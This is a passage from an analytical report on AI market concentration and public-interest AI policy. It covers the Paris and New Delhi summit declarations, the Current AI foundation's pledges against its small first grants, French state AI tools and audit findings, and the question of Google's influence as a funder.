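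Others saw hardly anything in the statement. Bradley said the January draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He was complaining about the lack of anything concrete on AI research and testing, but his description also fits the concentration clause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found the final text so vague that it urged countries not to sign. CSIS counted comparatively few concrete actions, and some European officials told it they were considering asking for no more summits.

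It is fair to call the statement's mention of market concentration "explicit", but "strong" is hard to defend, because the mention is only half a clause and creates no obligation that a government could break. The governments "affirmed" the priority that includes concentration. This is firmer than their wording on the safety commitments of earlier summits, which the eTrade for all commentary points out they merely "noted". In diplomatic language, that is not far from ignoring them.

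The signatories were more a hoped-for bloc than an actual one. India and China, which are hardly allies, supply more than half of the population that The Innovator counted. The Emirates signed a text against concentration while their fund MGX was backing OpenAI's Stargate project. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told The Innovator that he hoped countries would "end up with a third AI bloc" after further summits, so he evidently didn't think they had one yet. He suggested that they pool about 20 per cent of the underlying infrastructure and build their own industries on top. The nine founders of the platform were closer to doing this than the other signatories.

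### The 2026 declaration in New Delhi

The next summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention market concentration or competition between companies. Ninety countries endorsed it, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. The countries included China, France and, this time, the United States and Britain.

The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, already did not mention concentration. If anyone removed the subject, they did so before then. There is no evidence that India dropped it to win American support.

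The nearest replacement is a section on "democratizing AI resources". The governments recognised the importance of affordable access to the resources countries need to develop, adopt and deploy AI, and took note of a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The word "develop" partly preserves Bouverot's wish that countries should make AI as well as buy it. Support for openness became more cautious, and the statement now describes open-source applications as useful "where appropriate".

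Two officials from the Indian government's AI programme, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, presented the diffusion of AI as an answer to market concentration. In an opinion piece covered by The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026), they argued that wider access to computing power, data and ways of deploying AI would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers".

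Access and concentration can easily rise together, however. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google halved their prices for African start-ups, access would improve a great deal, and their combined share of the cloud market would probably rise. In an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called the focus on access too narrow to make AI democratic. Tang wanted organisations outside both the state and the market to share in governing the technology.

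## Current AI and the other open and public-interest projects

The summit statement committed no money to public-interest AI, but the French organisers had a separate foundation, Current AI, ready to fund it. The foundation launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million announced. The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, the business-software company Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*.

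Current AI planned to work on data, openness and accountability. Its data work would make valuable datasets more accessible in fields such as health, education and the media. Openness meant open standards and tools, and accountability meant auditing, transparency and public involvement. Macron said Current AI would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power, and so contribute to "diversifying the market". If he was right, users should have more suppliers to choose from, and the leading companies' market shares should eventually fall.

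Counts of the governments involved differ mainly because some include France and others don't. The launch release mentions eight governments but names nine country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) counts France plus eight others, which fits both numbers. The summit statement's list of founders of the Public Interest AI Platform is the same, except that it has India instead of Switzerland.

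The other eight's promises are less clear. Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* (2025) reported that Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria would be among the governments providing money. The launch release says only that the eight would support the partnership and gives no amount for any funder. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts the French contribution at 100 million euros, about a quarter of the total. If the contribution was 100 million dollars instead, France's share would be less than one percentage point lower at the exchange rate of the time.

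### Is data the bottleneck?

Martin Tisné was France's envoy, headed the AI Collaborative and founded Current AI, so he represented a government, a funder and the recipient at once. He told Kahn that data, not computing power, is the bottleneck for creating public goods in AI. Much of the data needed to help cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often hold it, but the public can't easily access it. In other cases, governments could create datasets that private companies cannot, as long as people's privacy is protected. Tisné also wanted to fund small models for specific uses, which he thought would be easier to deploy safely and would waste less energy.

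His claim is narrower than it sounds. A team that wants to predict crop disease from a government's soil records needs the records first, and can probably train a small model on rented chips for a modest sum. But a company that wants to compete with ChatGPT needs the tens or even hundreds of millions of euros that Google's Benoît Tabaka had mentioned to French deputies, mostly for computing. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, found that demand for AI computing infrastructure was growing much faster than supply, and that the French state would no longer be able to pay for most of that infrastructure.

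The best argument for Tisné's approach is that his budget is small. By Tabaka's estimate, 400 million dollars might pay for only a handful of large models. It is also less than half a per cent of the 109 billion euros of private investment that Macron had announced for French AI. Datasets are usually far cheaper, and many developers can use the same one. A small foundation can therefore reasonably spend its money on data even if computing power is the bigger obstacle across the market. If so, Macron's promise of access to computing power looks a bit optimistic.

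### From 400 million dollars to 3.2 million

A pledge is money promised in public, a commitment is money formally assigned, and a disbursement is money paid out. Current AI's 400 million dollars began as a pledge. Kahn called it an endowment, while the launch release called it an investment. The distinction affects how much Current AI can spend each year. A foundation funded by an endowment typically pays out about 5 per cent a year, which would be 20 million dollars, whereas spending the full amount over five years would allow 80 million a year.

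The foundation was slow to start. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and was still looking for its first chief executive in July. It then hired Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla and founded the educational-hardware company littleBits. Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. The Next Web reported that four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon shared 3.2 million dollars. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems.

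The grants amount to 0.8 per cent of the 400 million dollars and about 0.13 per cent of the 2.5 billion target. They are 16 per cent of what a 400-million-dollar endowment would typically pay out in a year. These percentages understate total spending because they leave out staff and the products that Current AI has developed with partners. Still, the average grant was 800,000 dollars, which is enough to collect recordings in many languages but not to train a leading model.

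The total does not seem to have grown much since the launch. Current AI described itself as backed by "over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web reported in July 2026 that commitments topped $400 million. The software developer Simon Willison used the same figure that month in *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), describing the money as "already committed". The sum is now usually called a commitment, but these figures don't show how much of it has reached the foundation. To meet its target by February 2030, Current AI would have to raise another $2.1 billion in just over three and a half years, or nearly $590 million a year, which is more than its launch total.

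### What the projects can change at each layer

Open datasets can help newcomers most where no usable data exist. Recordings in a neglected African language could let a start-up in Nairobi build a speech assistant. But Google could download the same recordings, build its own assistant and put it on millions of Android phones. The Amazon project avoids this by keeping its data inside the territory. Restricting access may do more than openness to stop the leading companies from extending their advantage, although restricted data are not a digital public good. Bdeir acknowledged that no grantee had fully resolved who owns the data.

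Current AI's best-known small-model project is Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with the Indian government's language unit and released it as open source. A farmer who uses one to ask about a sick plant doesn't need an American cloud service. This matters because, as the French competition authority found, running AI agents now costs far more than training them. But the device still needs a processor, and someone has to make the device and get it to farmers. Small models are also unlikely to replace the largest ones for the long programming and office tasks that companies give to AI agents.

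Audit tools could affect market share only indirectly. They could help a hospital check a little-known supplier's model instead of relying on a famous name. Free tools would also lower the fixed cost of complying with safety rules, and JD Vance thought such rules favour incumbents because of that cost. Both effects depend on buyers and regulators using the tools.

Open and public-interest projects hardly touch the chip layer. In July 2026 Current AI published the first version of its Gap Map, a catalogue of open-source AI. According to Willison, it describes 421 products from 228 organisations in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects, so fewer than one in twenty is hardware. The count does not measure quality or use, and another 24,400 items are still uncategorised, but one would expect a shortage of open hardware because advanced chips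 cost so much to make.

The map may be more useful for the other layers. Current AI called the open-source stack "seriously robust, but fragmented, duplicative" in a description reproduced in The Living Library's *Open Source AI Gap Map*. A funder who knows that many teams have built nearly the same tool can fund something else.

Current AI says it wants a complete open stack, from chips to apps, but none of the projects described so far adds a new supplier of AI chips or a large cloud provider. According to the Cour des comptes, a few private manufacturers make all the components used for AI, private companies own most data centres, and the largest digital companies and a few private investment funds finance almost all the growth of AI start-ups. A start-up that uses Current AI's datasets could still need the same companies for chips, cloud services and capital.

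Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026, is the test case for distribution. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. Some supplied a model, others safety software or computing power. Their speed supports the competition authority's finding that starting an AI agent business has become fairly easy. Growing Alpha Chat will be harder, because it has no phone operating system or office software through which to reach users, and the computing would quickly become expensive for whoever pays for it if many people used the chatbot.

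A government could solve part of this problem by becoming a large customer. According to the deputy Valentin's written question that July, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, France plans to give all its civil servants a single "sovereign" chatbot by the end of 2026. Choosing an open system would do more for that system's distribution than any grant Current AI has made so far.

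### The French state's own open tools

France's digital directorate, Dinum, runs Albert API, which lets public bodies use open models for tasks such as summarising and transcribing. The Cour des comptes reported that more than 200 public digital products used it and that it received 10,000 requests a day. That averages fewer than 50 requests a day per product, so many of the products are probably little used. The auditors also found too little objective evidence to judge Albert API's effect.

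Another French tool, Compar:IA, lets people compare chatbots in French and had more than a thousand visits a day. Large model developers now use it too. This is good for the quality of AI in French, but it also means a public project can end up helping the companies it was meant to offset.

The Cour des comptes argued that the state should not put a preference for free software ahead of finding lasting solutions or using public purchasing to strengthen suppliers, especially French ones. It also warned that Dinum's in-house tools might perform worse than what French software companies already sell. If ministries followed this advice, they might buy more from Mistral and build less on shared tools. That would help create a French champion, but it would spread the benefits less widely than the summit's organisers had proposed.

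### The charter, ROOST and AI Pioneers

Governments also adopted a charter on public-interest AI in Paris. The Cour des comptes listed it among the summit's texts, separately from the partnership to promote public-interest AI. A charter can give officials a common definition, but it does not fund datasets or computers. In November 2025 the court urged France to follow through on the summit's declarations and the launch of Current AI. The advice was reasonable, since Current AI had not yet made a grant.

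ROOST, a non-profit organisation launched at the summit, had the more limited purpose of providing free, open-source software for keeping online services safe. It started with about 27 million dollars for its first four years, and its founding backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its tools include Osprey, which Discord originally built for its own abuse investigations. The software helps small platforms that can't afford the safety teams of a large company. Its effect on concentration in AI is probably slight, since safety software is only a small part of what a newcomer has to pay for.

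AI Pioneers is a French subsidy programme run by the research institute Inria and the public investment bank Bpifrance. It funds ambitious public-private projects that could transform whole industries, and the government planned to spend 100 million euros on it. The Cour des comptes gave AlphaFold as the model for these projects. AlphaFold, the protein-prediction software that helped win its developers a Nobel Prize, came from Google DeepMind. As this choice suggests, public money spent in partnership with a dominant company can produce excellent science without making the market any less concentrated.

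In May 2026 the French government said that the programme's third phase was starting "in strategic partnership with Current AI", with an emphasis on Africa. *France 2030* (2026), the General Secretariat for Investment's English press release, then refers to a "potential collaboration". The French version, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *France 2030* (2026), calls it a "transfert potentiel", which could mean a transfer of technology or money. Neither version gives an amount, so the partnership can't be counted as a new contribution to Current AI.

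The same release repeated some of the language used at the Paris summit, including the complaint that a handful of players capture the data and value in AI production. In response, it announced a hackathon with the Data Labelling Association of Kenya and Yale University. Participants would map the workers behind the most widely used models and test ways of tracking each task's contribution, so that workers could be paid more fairly. A second hackathon would teach students to run AI on tiny devices that use little electricity and don't need a constant internet connection. Both subjects are sensible, but hackathons are a small response to the imbalance the release described.

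### How French AI pledges have fared before

Past French programmes give some idea of how much announced money gets spent. The Cour des comptes examined IA Booster, which helps smaller companies adopt AI. The government first planned to spend 25 million euros on it, then cut this to 10 million, all of which it committed. By June 2025, companies had benefited from 7.5 million, or 30 per cent of the original plan.

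Under the wider national AI strategy, the government allocated 1.1 billion euros for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had spent only 35 per cent of that allocation by the end of June 2025. The auditors also traced some of the support presented as part of the next phase to an existing cloud plan, including 100 million euros for cloud services and 70 million for computing capacity. Current AI has many other funders and may not repeat this record, but the record is a good reason to wait for payments before treating France's 100 million euros for Current AI as spent.

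In parliament, Valentin cited the auditors' findings and asked for a full account of the strategy's first two phases. He said three American companies held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, compared this with European companies' 25 per cent share in 2017, and called it a decline in sovereignty. The comparison doesn't show a decline, because it sets an American share against a European one. The 70 per cent figure would still be well above the top three's share worldwide. He also claimed that Mistral's main investors are not European, but the Dutch company ASML had become its largest shareholder in September 2025.

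Valentin did not mention Current AI. His concern was French sovereignty, for which the government has announced larger sums. He cited another 655 million euros for AI announced in June 2026, more than six times France's reported contribution to Current AI.

### Google as a funder

Google, one of the three leading developers of AI agents and one of the three largest cloud providers, is helping to fund Current AI, an alternative to both. The chief executive of the shopping service Instacart, who signed the open letter supporting Current AI, also sat on OpenAI's board. A foundation that depends on such backers might avoid projects that would take customers from them, even without being told to. For example, it could choose languages, health data and audits over a public cloud.

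Bdeir answers that the backers expect no financial return: "They're not investors, they're funders." This addresses only part of the objection, because Google can still benefit by training on the open datasets, as anyone can, and by improving its reputation through funding them. The AI Accountability Lab warned governments and philanthropies not to confuse "public interest" with "public utility". A free dataset can be useful to millions of people without reducing Google's power over them.

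Some evidence suggests that the money has not made Current AI timid. Bdeir has publicly accused Big Tech of building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", a criticism that plainly covers Google. Alpha Chat also competes with Google's assistant, at least in principle. Choosing data over computing power makes sense for a foundation of this size, whoever funds it.

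Bdeir was less convincing when asked whether 3.2 million dollars could make a difference. "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm," she replied. She is right about communities that want to keep their language alive, for whom one good dataset may matter more than a billion users. But Macron promised a more diverse market, and market concentration is by definition a question of scale. Alpha Chat would have to win a noticeable share of users to reduce it.

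Google's potential influence also depends on how much it gave. Current AI could lose a contribution of 5 million dollars and carry on almost unchanged, but if Google gave 100 million, as much as France reportedly promised, a threat to withdraw would be hard to ignore. Publishing each funder's commitment and payments would let outsiders judge that influence.
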